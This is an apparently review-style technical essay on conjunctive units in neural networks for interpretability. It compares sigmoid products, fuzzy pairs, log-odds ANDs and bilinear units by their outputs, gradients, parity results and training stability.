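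In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the Universal AND problem to see what it would learn. The standard version had 100 inputs, with exactly three present at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units. A second layer had to read out 4,950 ANDs, one for each pair of inputs. Most pairs have neither input present, so Newgas weighted the examples so that pairs with zero, one and two inputs present counted equally in training.

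The network didn't learn sparse random connections. Almost every weight into a unit took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, and class C has the negative weight for both. Class B1 has the positive weight for v₁ and the negative one for v₂, and B2 has the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present, their outputs are:

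| Class | Factor in the readout | Neither input | Only v₁ | Only v₂ | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | −4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | +4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout (weighted sum) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the four classes computes AND on its own, but the combination A − B1 − B2 + C does. Class A comes closest, but it outputs 0.15 for one input alone, more than half its output for both. B1 outputs the same 0.15 for v₁ alone, and B2 does for v₂ alone, so subtracting them removes the error. Adding C corrects the case with neither input present, where all four classes output their bias.

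A unit's class depends on the pair of inputs, so the same unit may be in class A for inputs 1 and 2 and in class B1 for inputs 1 and 3. Every unit therefore contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. This remained true when Newgas gave the network as many units as ANDs, which would have allowed a perfect solution with one unit per AND.

Newgas's explanation is that averaging over more units reduces noise. If each of 1,000 units connected to each input with probability 0.05, a pair of inputs would share only two or three units, while the dense circuit uses all 1,000. Each unit in the dense circuit is noisier because more of the other inputs affect it, but by Newgas's approximate calculation the circuit still has lower error when few inputs are present. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours many small contributions over a few large ones. With ten or more of the 100 inputs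 present, the network often stopped computing ANDs and output roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂).

Training may contribute less to the circuit than it seems to. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

It is also unclear which of the two toy results better models real networks. In the formulas from Adler and colleagues, each input has one partner, so the two partners can share a private code. In the Universal AND problem, each input has 99 partners and can't share a private code with all of them. A language model presumably has to compute AND for only some pairs, which puts it somewhere between the two.

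The loss function can also determine whether features share units, even when the architecture and task stay the same. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the task was to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, which involves no ANDs. Networks trained on squared error handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. Networks trained on higher powers of the error, which penalize large errors more, learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that in the fourth-power case, each input used five to seven of the 50 hidden units and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs.

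### Word sequences in language models

Language models constantly have to compute at least one kind of conjunction. A word or phrase is often split across several tokens, so the model must combine the current token with earlier ones to recognise it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early example, in which researchers found units that responded to "Libertarian", a word split into the tokens "Libert" and "arian" in their model.

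In the classic study of such units, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia language models for units that each detect one of 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A good detector for "social security" should ignore "social" followed by any other word and "security" preceded by any other word. For every term, they found many single units that made this distinction almost perfectly.

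On a wider range of text, those units also fired on many different unrelated sequences, so they looked much less like clean ANDs. One unit responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when Gurnee and colleagues added up three units that each responded to "social security", the sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Overlapping codes would produce this result, since the three units share one phrase and differ in their other triggers.

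Word sequences suit this scheme unusually well because only one two-token sequence can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere at the same position. Units in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as expected if they activate only when several inputs are present at once. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that a feature that needs several units isn't necessarily in superposition, because it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own unit.

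More recent work traces how a model combines the two tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token into two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They measured how well the model reconstructed a word by how closely its late-layer state for the split word matched its state for the whole word. They then paired split words that the model reconstructed well with ones it didn't, and copied activations from the first into the second.

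When the two words differed only in their first token, copying the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. When they differed only in their second token, copying the attention output closed 1%, while copying the feed-forward layer's output closed 53%. So attention brings over information about the first token, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the second. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested.

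Busigin and Pinter also argue that this combination is continuous rather than a discrete lookup. When they scaled the feed-forward layer's output from zero up to its normal strength, the match rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. I don't think this rules out AND-like units, because scaling the output changes the result only after the units have combined their operands. Testing for a threshold would require varying the units' input and checking whether their outputs jump. The paper's experiments also treat the feed-forward layer as a whole, so they don't show how many units help recognise any one word.

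Some units in a language model are easier to interpret than the early word-sequence units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines a circuit of 500 nodes that makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them. Several of the circuit's feed-forward units have recognisable grammatical roles. In general, middle-layer units encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and very late ones encode the form of the coming verb. One late unit fires before forms of "be". But a unit for English singular nouns and pronouns also responds, with the opposite sign, to various Russian ones.

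### Conjunctions in a network's outputs

A different approach ignores the units and looks for conjunctions in what the network does. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, take one input, such as a prompt, and choose about ten parts of it, such as ten words. They mask every possible subset of these parts and record one number from the network each time, for example its score for a particular answer. Then they describe all the results with a single formula:

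output = Σ (AND effect of S, if all of S is visible) + Σ (OR effect of S, if any of S is visible)

Here S runs over the subsets of the ten parts. Suppose the score is 0 with two words masked, 1 with only one visible and 5 with both visible. Each word then has an effect of 1, and their AND has an effect of 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. This extra joint effect makes a pair worth a conjunctive unit, so designers can use the method to look for candidate pairs in an existing model.

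Ten parts give 1,024 masked versions and 2,048 possible effects. That many adjustable numbers can fit any network exactly, so the fit alone is uninformative. But on average only 10 to 79 of the effects were large, depending on the model, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997. Zhang and colleagues found this in image classifiers, in a network for 3D shapes and in language models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Different language models also shared many of their interactions on the same input, especially those involving only one or two words.

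This is good evidence that a short list of ANDs and ORs can summarise how a network responds when parts of one input go missing, but we learn very little from it about individual units. The interactions depend only on the outputs, so two networks with different internals would have the same interactions if they gave the same outputs. A strong AND between "not" and "good" could come from one unit, a code across hundreds of units, a combination of several layers, or even a single curved function applied to the sum of two separate effects. Zhang and colleagues attribute the interactions to the whole network, not to particular units.

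They also prove a bound on the number of large interactions that doesn't depend on the architecture. The bound requires only that the average output rises steadily and smoothly as more of the input becomes visible. Many networks should therefore have sparse interactions, even if they contain nothing like an AND unit. The operands are also limited to the words of one particular prompt, so an AND between "dogs" and "are" isn't yet a rule about plural subjects and verbs.

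### Giving each conjunction one place

Conjunctive units are meant to give "A and B" its own unit, with A and B as separate values that a person can inspect. This would also make the conjunction easier to edit. To remove "x₃ AND x₁₁" from the 16-unit network above, we would have to adjust six units, one of which is also used for three other ANDs. If the conjunction had its own unit, we could set that unit's output weights to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

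With one unit per AND, 10,000 units compute 10,000 ANDs, while the random construction gives approximate readings of almost half a million. A single unit also can't average away noise as a code of 25 units can, so its operands have to be cleaner. These drawbacks are easier to accept if a network needs only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

Changing the form of the unit doesn't guarantee that each conjunction will stay in one unit, either. Both toy studies found conjunctions spread across several units in networks that had room for separate ones. The pressures that probably caused this, such as noise and weight decay, remain when the units multiply their operands. For example, removing Oskin's unit for separating function words from content words barely affected the model.

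## Choosing the form of the unit

A unit that keeps "A and B" in one place needs two separate operands and a rule for combining them. Each form in this section starts from two weighted sums of the same input, x and y, where a positive sum means that the operand is probably present. Some forms combine x and y directly. Others first squeeze them into the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), also known as the sigmoid. With a = σ(x) and b = σ(y), the candidates are:

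| Form | Formula | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded sum | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0 to 1 |
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0 to 1 |
| Product of sigmoids | a·b | 0 to 1 |
| Fuzzy pair (two units) | a·b and a·(1 − b) | 0 to 1 |
| Log-odds AND | log of the odds a·b / (1 − a·b) | any number |
| Raw product | x·y | any number |

The same five inputs give quite different outputs:

| x | y | Thresholded sum | Minimum | a·b | a·(1 − b) | Log-odds AND, exact | Log-odds AND, approximate | x·y |
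|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −2.00 | −2 | −12 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −2 | −12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −3.41 | −3 | 2 |

In the second row, an ordinary unit that adds x and y would get 4 and fire strongly, even though y is absent. None of the AND forms makes this mistake. Even the thresholded sum avoids it, because a can't exceed 1 and so a + b − 1 can't exceed b. The raw product fails in the last row, where two absent operands produce the same output as two present ones.

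### Three ANDs for bounded operands

The thresholded sum, the minimum and the product correspond to different assumptions about how two features overlap. Suppose the features are present with probabilities a and b. If they overlap as little as possible, the probability that both are present is max(a + b − 1, 0). If they overlap as much as possible, it's min(a, b), and if they're independent, it's a·b. The minimum is right for "dog" and "Labrador", because one feature implies the other. This is only a rough guide, because a trained network's operands may not be accurate probabilities.

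With two operands at 0.9, the thresholded sum gives 0.80, the minimum 0.90 and the product 0.81, so the choice hardly affects the output. With ten operands at 0.9, the thresholded sum gives 0, the minimum 0.90 and the product 0.35. The thresholded sum falls fastest because small shortfalls add up, as they do in an ordinary unit that computes an AND of many inputs.

### An AND for log-odds

Lowe and colleagues start from the idea that a weighted sum measures evidence. The log-odds of an event with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number and is 0 at even odds. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, much as inputs add up in a weighted sum. Lowe and colleagues therefore wanted an AND whose inputs and output are log-odds.

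If x and y are the log-odds of two independent features, the probability that both are present is

p = σ(x)·σ(y) = 1 / ((1 + e⁻ˣ)(1 + e⁻ʸ))

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1/p = 1 + e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾. Subtracting 1 leaves (1 − p)/p, which is the odds upside down, so

AND(x, y) = log(p/(1 − p)) = −log(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾)

For log-odds of 2 and 1, the three terms are 0.135, 0.368 and 0.050. They add up to 0.553, and the result is about 0.59. For −2 and −1, they add up to 30.19, and the result is about −3.41. The exact log-odds AND is the product of sigmoids expressed as log-odds, so converting 0.59 back to a probability gives 0.64, as in the table.

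Computing exponentials and logarithms for every unit is slow, so Lowe and colleagues use an approximation:

AND(x, y) ≈ x + y if both are negative, and min(x, y) otherwise

This works because the largest of the three terms in the exact formula usually dominates. Keeping only that term gives the smallest of x, y and x + y, which is the same rule. The approximation gives 1 for the inputs 2 and 1, and −3 for −2 and −1. It is never too low, and it is too high by at most log 3, or about 1.10, because the three terms add up to at most three times the largest. Lowe and colleagues put the largest error at 1, but at x = y = 0 it is about 1.10. Using min(x, y) everywhere would be less accurate. It would give −2 for −2 and −1, although two unlikely features are less likely to occur together than either is alone.

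The derivation assumes that features are independent, but training doesn't keep them independent. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to recognise excerpts from Bach chorales and measured the correlations between weighted sums. Sums that fed the same unit became anti-correlated, while sums that fed different units were roughly independent. Operands that tend to exclude each other are rarely both true, so the network probably wasn't using these units mainly to detect conjunctions.

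### Turning an AND into an OR

The matching approximation for OR is x + y if both are positive, and max(x, y) otherwise. The two functions are mirror images:

AND(x, y) = −OR(−x, −y)

AND can be computed from OR by flipping the signs of the inputs and the output. Flipping the sign of a log-odds negates the feature, so this is the logical rule that "A and B" means the same as "not (not-A or not-B)". For example, OR(−2, −1) is −1, and flipping the sign gives 1, which is AND(2, 1).

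A network can make these sign changes in its existing weights, since training can give any weight either sign. If you negate all the weights and biases going into a layer of AND units, negate all the weights coming out, and replace every AND with an OR, the layer still computes exactly the same function. For this reason, Lowe and colleagues report results for OR units and don't test AND units on their own.

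A unit with an "AND" activation function therefore doesn't necessarily compute an AND of the features a person would name. Suppose x is evidence that a word is *not* a verb, y is evidence that it is *not* plural, and the unit has a negative output weight. The unit then contributes "verb or plural".

Products of sigmoids have nearly the same symmetry. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), negating the incoming weights turns a·b into

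(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b − a·b)

where a + b − a·b is the usual fuzzy OR. A negative output weight and a constant then give the OR itself. This case is easier to notice, though. If the underlying features are rare, the negated operands are near 1 on almost all inputs, so the unit is nearly always on. Anyone naming an operand with an average near 1 should therefore check whether its absence is the more meaningful event.

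### Multiplying without bounds

Many current language models already multiply two weighted sums in each hidden unit, after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. A bilinear unit is the raw product, without the nonlinearity. Sharkey argued in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) that this makes a layer much easier to analyse mathematically. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed the idea into a method for reading trained weights.

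If the layer's inputs are h₁, h₂ and so on, and the two sums have weights w and v, then

x·y = Σ wᵢvⱼhᵢhⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j

The weights therefore form a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Because hᵢhⱼ and hⱼhᵢ are equal, only the average of wᵢvⱼ and wⱼvᵢ matters. Entries off the diagonal show how strongly two inputs act together, and entries on the diagonal show the effect of each input's square. A layer's tables can be added up for any output direction, which isn't possible with GELU units.

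In such a table, an AND is a large entry for a pair of input features whose diagonal entries are near zero. Pearce and colleagues found one in a six-layer model trained on simple stories, for an output feature that raises the scores of words like "good" after a negation. The input features for "not" and for upcoming negative words had strong joint entries and negligible diagonal entries, so the output needs both. They chose this example because it was unusually clear. Many units also contribute to the output direction, so no single unit has to compute the AND.

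A raw product is hard to interpret as an individual unit because its operands have no fixed sign or scale. Negating both w and v leaves the output unchanged, and so does multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10. So an operand might mean "plural" or "not plural", and a value of 3 might be large or small. A sigmoid removes this freedom because rescaling a weighted sum changes how the operand responds.

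The raw product is positive when both sums are negative, just as when both are positive, and this is occasionally useful. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier to answer "true" when an image resembled either a particular handwritten digit or its photographic negative, and found that a single direction in its weights captured almost the whole rule. For an AND, however, a designer would have to keep both sums from going negative.

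### How strongly the operands learn

The forms also differ in their gradients. A gradient measures how much the output changes for a small change in an operand, and training adjusts each weight in proportion to it. If the gradient is zero, that input doesn't change the operand's weights.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared gradients for many fuzzy ANDs. They were writing logical rules into a network's loss function and not into its hidden units, but the formulas are the same:

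- The thresholded sum passes a gradient of 1 to both operands if a + b is above 1, and otherwise passes nothing. With n operands drawn uniformly at random, it passes a gradient on only 1/n! of inputs, which is half for two operands and 1 in 24 for four.
- The minimum passes a gradient of 1 to the lower operand and nothing to the other.
- The product passes b to a, and a to b.

When gradient steps from random starting values were used to make the formula "(a and b) or (c and not a)" true, the thresholded sum succeeded from about 83.5% of starting points and the minimum succeeded from all of them. On "(a or b) and (not a or c)", however, the minimum reached the best solution from only 88.8% of starting points. The gradient can reverse direction when the value of a crosses 0.5, which leaves the process stuck.

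Van Krieken and colleagues criticise the product because its gradient is weakest when both operands are low, which is when the conjunction is furthest from true. This is a drawback in a loss function that encodes a known rule, but it may be partly an advantage in a hidden unit, since most inputs have nothing to do with a given conjunction and shouldn't change it much. However, a unit whose operands are low on every input will learn very slowly.

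For a fair comparison between bounded and unbounded forms, we need the gradients for the weighted sums x and y, which include the slope of the sigmoid:

| Form | x = 2, y = 1 | x = 6, y = −2 | x = −2, y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded sum | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0, 0 |
| Minimum | 0, 0.20 | 0, 0.10 | 0.10, 0 |
| Product of sigmoids | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Log-odds AND, exact | 0.33, 0.76 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.76 |
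| Log-odds AND, approximate | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Raw product | 1, 2 | −2, 6 | −1, −2 |

Each cell gives the gradient for x and then for y. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the bounded forms all have much smaller gradients. The log-odds AND has its largest combined gradient when both operands are absent, which is where the product has its smallest. The raw product's gradients are negative in that case, so a training step to raise the output pushes both operands further below zero.

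In the fuzzy pair, a receives a gradient of b from one unit and 1 − b from the other. These can't both be small, so a can always learn from at least one of the two units. The other operand, b, receives a from one unit and −a from the other, so it learns only from inputs on which a is present. This may help explain why the second operand was near 0.5 in the deeper layers of Oskin's first model, where the average of the first operand was low.

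### When one operand has nothing to add

A network may need far fewer conjunctions than it has units, so it matters what a unit can do when a second operand isn't useful. If training shrinks the weights of y to zero, then b = σ(0) = 0.5, and both a·b and a·(1 − b) equal a/2. The unit is then an ordinary sigmoid unit with half the output, and larger output weights can compensate for the halving. Oskin concludes that the fuzzy units in the deeper layers of the first model had become ordinary sigmoid units in this way.

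If the same thing happens in a raw product, y is 0 and so is the output. Oskin argues that a raw product has only one way to respond to a single operand, which is to make both sums point in the same direction and output a square. That's true for units without biases. With biases p and q, Pearce and colleagues note that the product expands to

(x + p)(y + q) = x·y + q·x + p·y + p·q

so setting the weights of y to zero leaves q·(x + p), an ordinary linear unit. In practice, they report, training often fails to use this option and finds squared patterns instead. Even when training does find it, the result has no threshold, unlike the sigmoid that remains in a bounded unit.

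With biases, the log-odds AND also has a fallback. When y is a large constant, the approximate version outputs x unchanged for ordinary values of x. When y is 0, it outputs min(x, 0), which is a ReLU with its input and output negated.

But Oskin points out that a fuzzy unit acting as a GELU wastes parameters, because it has twice the input weights of a real GELU unit and doesn't use its second weighted sum. However, in the later models that let each unit blend its fuzzy operation with a GELU, every unit kept a fuzzy share of at least about 20%, even without a penalty on the GELU share.

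### Two units from one pair of operands

Oskin presents A·(1 − B) as the feature that sets the fuzzy pair apart from earlier multiplicative units. It adds a clean form of negation that raw products lack, but no ability that products of sigmoids don't already have. Negating the weights of y turns b into 1 − b, so a plain product of sigmoids can learn "A and not B" as easily as "A and B". Negating those weights in the fuzzy pair only swaps its two units, so which of them contains the "not" is a matter of convention.

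The real advantage of the pair is that two units share their operands, which saves weights. Each weighted sum needs one list of incoming weights, and each unit needs one list of outgoing weights. All these lists have the same length, so we can compare designs by counting them. A standard layer with 3,072 GELU units has 6,144 lists, which would pay for:

| Form | Lists per operand pair | Operand pairs | Hidden units |
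|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | – (2 per unit) | – | 3,072 |
| One product per pair (raw or sigmoid) | 3 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Fuzzy pair | 4 | 1,536 | 3,072 |

In general, a layer with k units per operand pair matches a GELU layer of width d when it has m pairs and (2 + k)·m = 2d. Oskin's main model mixes the two kinds. Each layer keeps 2,304 GELU units and spends the remaining 1,536 lists on 384 fuzzy pairs, which gives 768 fuzzy units. The total is again 3,072 hidden units and exactly as many weights as the baseline. (The mixture is there because layers made mostly of fuzzy units fail during training.)

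Lowe and colleagues faced the same issue, since their units also turn two sums into one output. In tests on features from a pretrained image network, they used 650 weighted sums per layer in networks with two-input units and 512 in ReLU networks, to keep the number of parameters similar.

Sharing operands has a cost: because A·B + A·(1 − B) = A, each pair provides only one plain feature and one product. To see how this limits the pair, let r be the pattern that the AND unit writes to the residual stream and s the pattern that the AND-NOT unit writes. Together they write

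r·A·B + s·A·(1 − B) = s·A + (r − s)·A·B

The pair writes s whenever A is present and adds r − s if B is also present. If training makes r and s equal, B has no effect, even if B is a perfectly crisp detector. The pair also can't write anything when B is present without A. A third unit, (1 − A)·B, would fix this, but each operand set would then need five lists, and the layer would have room for only about 1,229 pairs.

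All of these forms restrict what a unit detects but let it write any pattern. In attention layers, Oskin also tried restricting the output instead, by forcing each head's output to correspond to words in the vocabulary. The heads then learned constants that ignored the input, because a constant is enough to reproduce how common each word is. The same bounded forms worked in attention when the output was left unrestricted. Without adding weights, a head can either apply a sigmoid to each number it passes on or split those numbers into two halves that serve as A and B.

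### A comparison on parity

To compare the forms on a task where multiplication helps, Oskin used parity, which means deciding whether a string of N bits has an odd or even number of 1s. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the answer is the product of all the bits.

The networks had no attention. A linear layer turned the bits into 128 numbers, one to four feed-forward layers processed them, and a final linear layer gave the answer. Each feed-forward layer consisted entirely of one kind of unit and added its output to its input, as in a transformer. Oskin trained networks on strings of 1 to 12 bits and counted a length as solved if the best accuracy reached 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The table gives the greatest length solved, averaged over five random seeds, with a layer width of 256:

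| Unit | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Raw product | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Product of sigmoids | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fuzzy pair | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

With raw products, one layer can multiply at most two bits together, and each further layer doubles that limit. The results follow this pattern up to three layers. Four layers could in principle handle 16 bits, and Oskin expects that longer training would take raw products past 8 bits.

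Both bounded forms do well with a single layer and gain little from more layers. Oskin's explanation is that products of numbers between 0 and 1 stay between 0 and 1, so the final layer can safely add many of them, while sums of raw products can become very large. Another, simpler reason the raw product does poorly with one layer is that a sum of raw products never multiplies more than two bits together, however many units the layer has, while the sigmoid's curve lets a bounded unit respond to more complicated combinations of bits.

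A second experiment gives reason to doubt Oskin's interpretation that the one-layer results show bounded products use parameters most efficiently. Oskin varied the width of one-layer networks from 16 to 256, using four seeds, and the results barely changed. The fuzzy pair solved 8 bits at every width, the product of sigmoids solved 7, and GELU solved 6, except at width 128, where it solved 7. The number of units therefore isn't what limits these networks.

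Parity doesn't require products either. N threshold units are enough to compute the parity of N bits, although Oskin describes it as needing exponentially many. The first unit detects "at least 1 of N", the second "at least 2 of N", and so on, and their outputs get alternating weights of +1 and −1. If a string has three 1s, the first three units fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1; if it has four, the total is 0. A layer of 16 GELU units is large enough for a smooth version of this solution for 8 bits, so the experiment is better evidence about what training finds within a fixed number of steps than about what each kind of unit can represent.

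The AND-NOT unit seems to contribute little. The fuzzy pair beats the product of sigmoids by one bit at one layer, consistently across widths, and by one bit at four layers, but they tie at two and three layers. Oskin likewise attributes most of the performance to bounded multiplication and values the explicit "not" mainly for readability.

Lowe and colleagues ran a smaller parity test with a unit that matches the task even more closely. Their XNOR unit, which is positive when its two operands have the same sign, outputs the smaller of |x| and |y| with the sign of x·y. It behaves like a raw product, except that its size can't exceed that of either operand. With four inputs and hidden layers of four and two units, the XNOR network reached 100% accuracy with only a few connections, arranged in pairs. A ReLU network of the same layout reached 60%. Larger ReLU networks did better, but their weights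 stayed dense, which made their solutions harder to read than the XNOR network's.

### Which form to use

A bounded product seems the best starting point for a language model whose units a person will read one at a time. It has a fixed scale, is near zero when either operand is absent, and can fall back to a single operand. It's less clear whether the fuzzy pair or a plain product of sigmoids would work better in a language model, because Oskin compared them only on parity. With the same number of weights, the plain product provides 2,048 separate conjunctions, while the fuzzy pair provides 1,536, each with its own AND-NOT unit. The pair makes sense if "A and B" and "A and not B" should often lead to different outputs.

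The log-odds AND suits cases where weak gradients are the main concern, because its approximate version always passes a full gradient to at least one operand. However, it is harder to interpret because its output doesn't settle at zero when the conjunction is false. The more clearly both operands are absent, the more negative the output becomes (inputs of −2 and −1 give −3). The unit therefore writes to the residual stream even when its conjunction is clearly false, so a person reading the network can't ignore it on those inputs.

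The raw product suits interpretability work that analyses a whole layer's weights instead of naming individual units. It also gains the most from depth, at least on parity.

The minimum is worth considering for conjunctions of many operands, or of operands that imply one another, if training can work when only one operand receives a gradient at a time. The thresholded sum is the only bounded form here that outputs exactly zero over a wide range of inputs, which makes it easy to see when a unit is inactive. But its gradient is also zero on those inputs, so a unit that comes to output zero on all of its training data can't recover.

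## Training the units so that they stay alive and decisive

The gradient through a product of sigmoids is never exactly zero, but it can be so small that the operands barely learn. A penalty meant to make operands decisive can also leave them stuck at 0 or 1 on every input. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from single training runs of Oskin's language models.

### Saturated operands learn slowly

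As before, let x and y be the two weighted sums, with a = σ(x) and b = σ(y). The slope of the sigmoid at x is a(1 − a), so the gradients of the product a·b are

a(1 − a)·b for x, and a·b(1 − b) for y

The slope is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as a approaches 0 or 1. An operand in these flat regions is called saturated.

| x | y | a | b | Gradient for x | Gradient for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
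| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| −4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| −8 | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |

When both sums are −8, the gradient is about a million times smaller than when both are 0. An operand that is off when it should be on learns mainly from inputs where the other operand is on.

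The analysis of fuzzy operators by van Krieken and colleagues covers only the part of this problem that comes from the other operands' values. That part matters more as conjunctions get longer, because each operand's gradient is the product of those values. With ten operands at 0.5, each gradient is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

Their remedy is to maximise the logarithm of the product. The gradient with respect to a is then 1/a, regardless of the other operands. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope gives a gradient of 1 − a with respect to x, which is largest when the operand is absent. This works in a loss function, where the conjunction is the last step. It doesn't suit a hidden unit, because log a + log b is 0 when both operands are present and strongly negative when either is absent, so the unit's output would be largest in magnitude when its conjunction is false.

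Slow learning is partly unavoidable if operands are to be decisive. For a crisp value, within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the slope is at most 0.09. This does no harm to an operand that already detects something useful, but an operand that saturates too early will struggle to recover. (Oskin trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This partly makes up for small gradients, though it magnifies noise as well.)

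### Raising the share of fuzzy units

In the first paper's main model, fuzzy units made up a quarter of each feed-forward layer. To see how high this share could go, Oskin trained models that differed only in this share for one epoch, about 273,000 steps. After the first 15,000 steps, an automatic rule stopped any run whose perplexity over the latest steps exceeded 100.

| Fuzzy share | Outcome | Step at which the run diverged |
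|---|---|---|
| 25% | finished | – |
| 50% | finished | – |
| 75% | diverged | about 136,000 |
| 90% | diverged | about 24,000 |
| 95% | diverged | about 32,000 |
| 100% | diverged | about 16,000 |

The 90% and 95% runs are out of order, which Oskin attributes to noise between runs. The fully fuzzy run ended just after the stopping rule took effect, so its problems may have started earlier.

The failures were sudden. At step 123,000 the 75% model had a perplexity of about 38 and seemed to be training normally. 13,000 steps later, its perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps. Even a model with fuzzy units in only the first layer eventually diverged, at step 202,000.

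A high fuzzy share also made predictions worse in a model that finished training. On held-out text, perplexity was 21.6 for the 50% model, 19.1 for the 25% model and 19.0 for the GELU baseline.

One possible cause was that the layers wrote ever larger vectors to the residual stream. The fuzzy units' own outputs can't exceed 1, but their output weights can grow without limit. Oskin tried two remedies on the fully fuzzy model:

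- Rescaling each layer's output to a fixed size moved the divergence from about step 16,500 to step 19,000. This is strong evidence against the explanation, because the layer's writes could no longer grow. The delay is small enough to be noise.
- Adding a linear path alongside the fuzzy units moved the divergence to step 69,000. Oskin presents this as another way to limit the writes, but a linear path doesn't limit anything. It does give gradients a route that can't saturate, so the longer delay fits a gradient problem better.

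Oskin therefore suspects that saturated products make the loss explode, but calls this explanation unverified. The evidence for it is that the operands' incoming weights grew two- to four-fold during training, and about half of the operand values ended up in the flat regions of the sigmoid. However, the small gradients in those regions would normally slow learning, not make the loss explode. Oskin suggests that the gradients are also erratic, because the slope changes sharply as an operand moves in and out of saturation.

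A related failure in attention layers shows that large writes can still be part of the problem. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin passed the values of some attention heads through a sigmoid, without any products. Models with 6 or all 12 of their 12 heads bounded trained normally, but models with 9 bounded heads diverged at both 4 and 12 layers. When the 12-layer run ended, between 68% and 99% of the bounded values in layers 2 to 4 were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The three ordinary heads wrote vectors of size 441 in layer 2 and 523 in layer 3, while the bounded heads' writes were around 3.

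Oskin's explanation is that the bounded heads froze and the few ordinary heads grew to compensate, which saturated the bounded heads further. The measurements come from about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so they can't show whether the freezing or the growth came first. Heads that used fuzzy pairs trained without trouble at the same 9-to-3 split.

### Crisp operands that detect nothing

Without pressure toward 0 or 1, an operand's value can stay near 0.5, where the operand is neither clearly present nor absent. Oskin's crispness penalty adds v(1 − v) to the loss for every operand value v. The penalty is largest at v = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0 at v = 0 and v = 1.

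Suppose an operand has mean μ over many inputs. The average of v² is μ² plus the variance, so the average penalty is

average of v(1 − v) = μ − μ² − variance = μ(1 − μ) − variance

The identity shows why the penalty can't tell a useful detector from a useless one:

| Operand | Mean | μ(1 − μ) | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 10% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
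| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on 10% of inputs, otherwise 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.058 | 0.09 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The perfect detector in the first row and the two constants all score zero. The imperfect detector in the fourth row, which is closer to what a network has partway through training, scores worse than an uninformative constant.

If the mean stays fixed, the penalty falls as the variance rises, so Oskin's description of it as "a variance-minimizer in disguise" isn't quite right. The problem is that the mean can move to 0 or 1, where the variance disappears.

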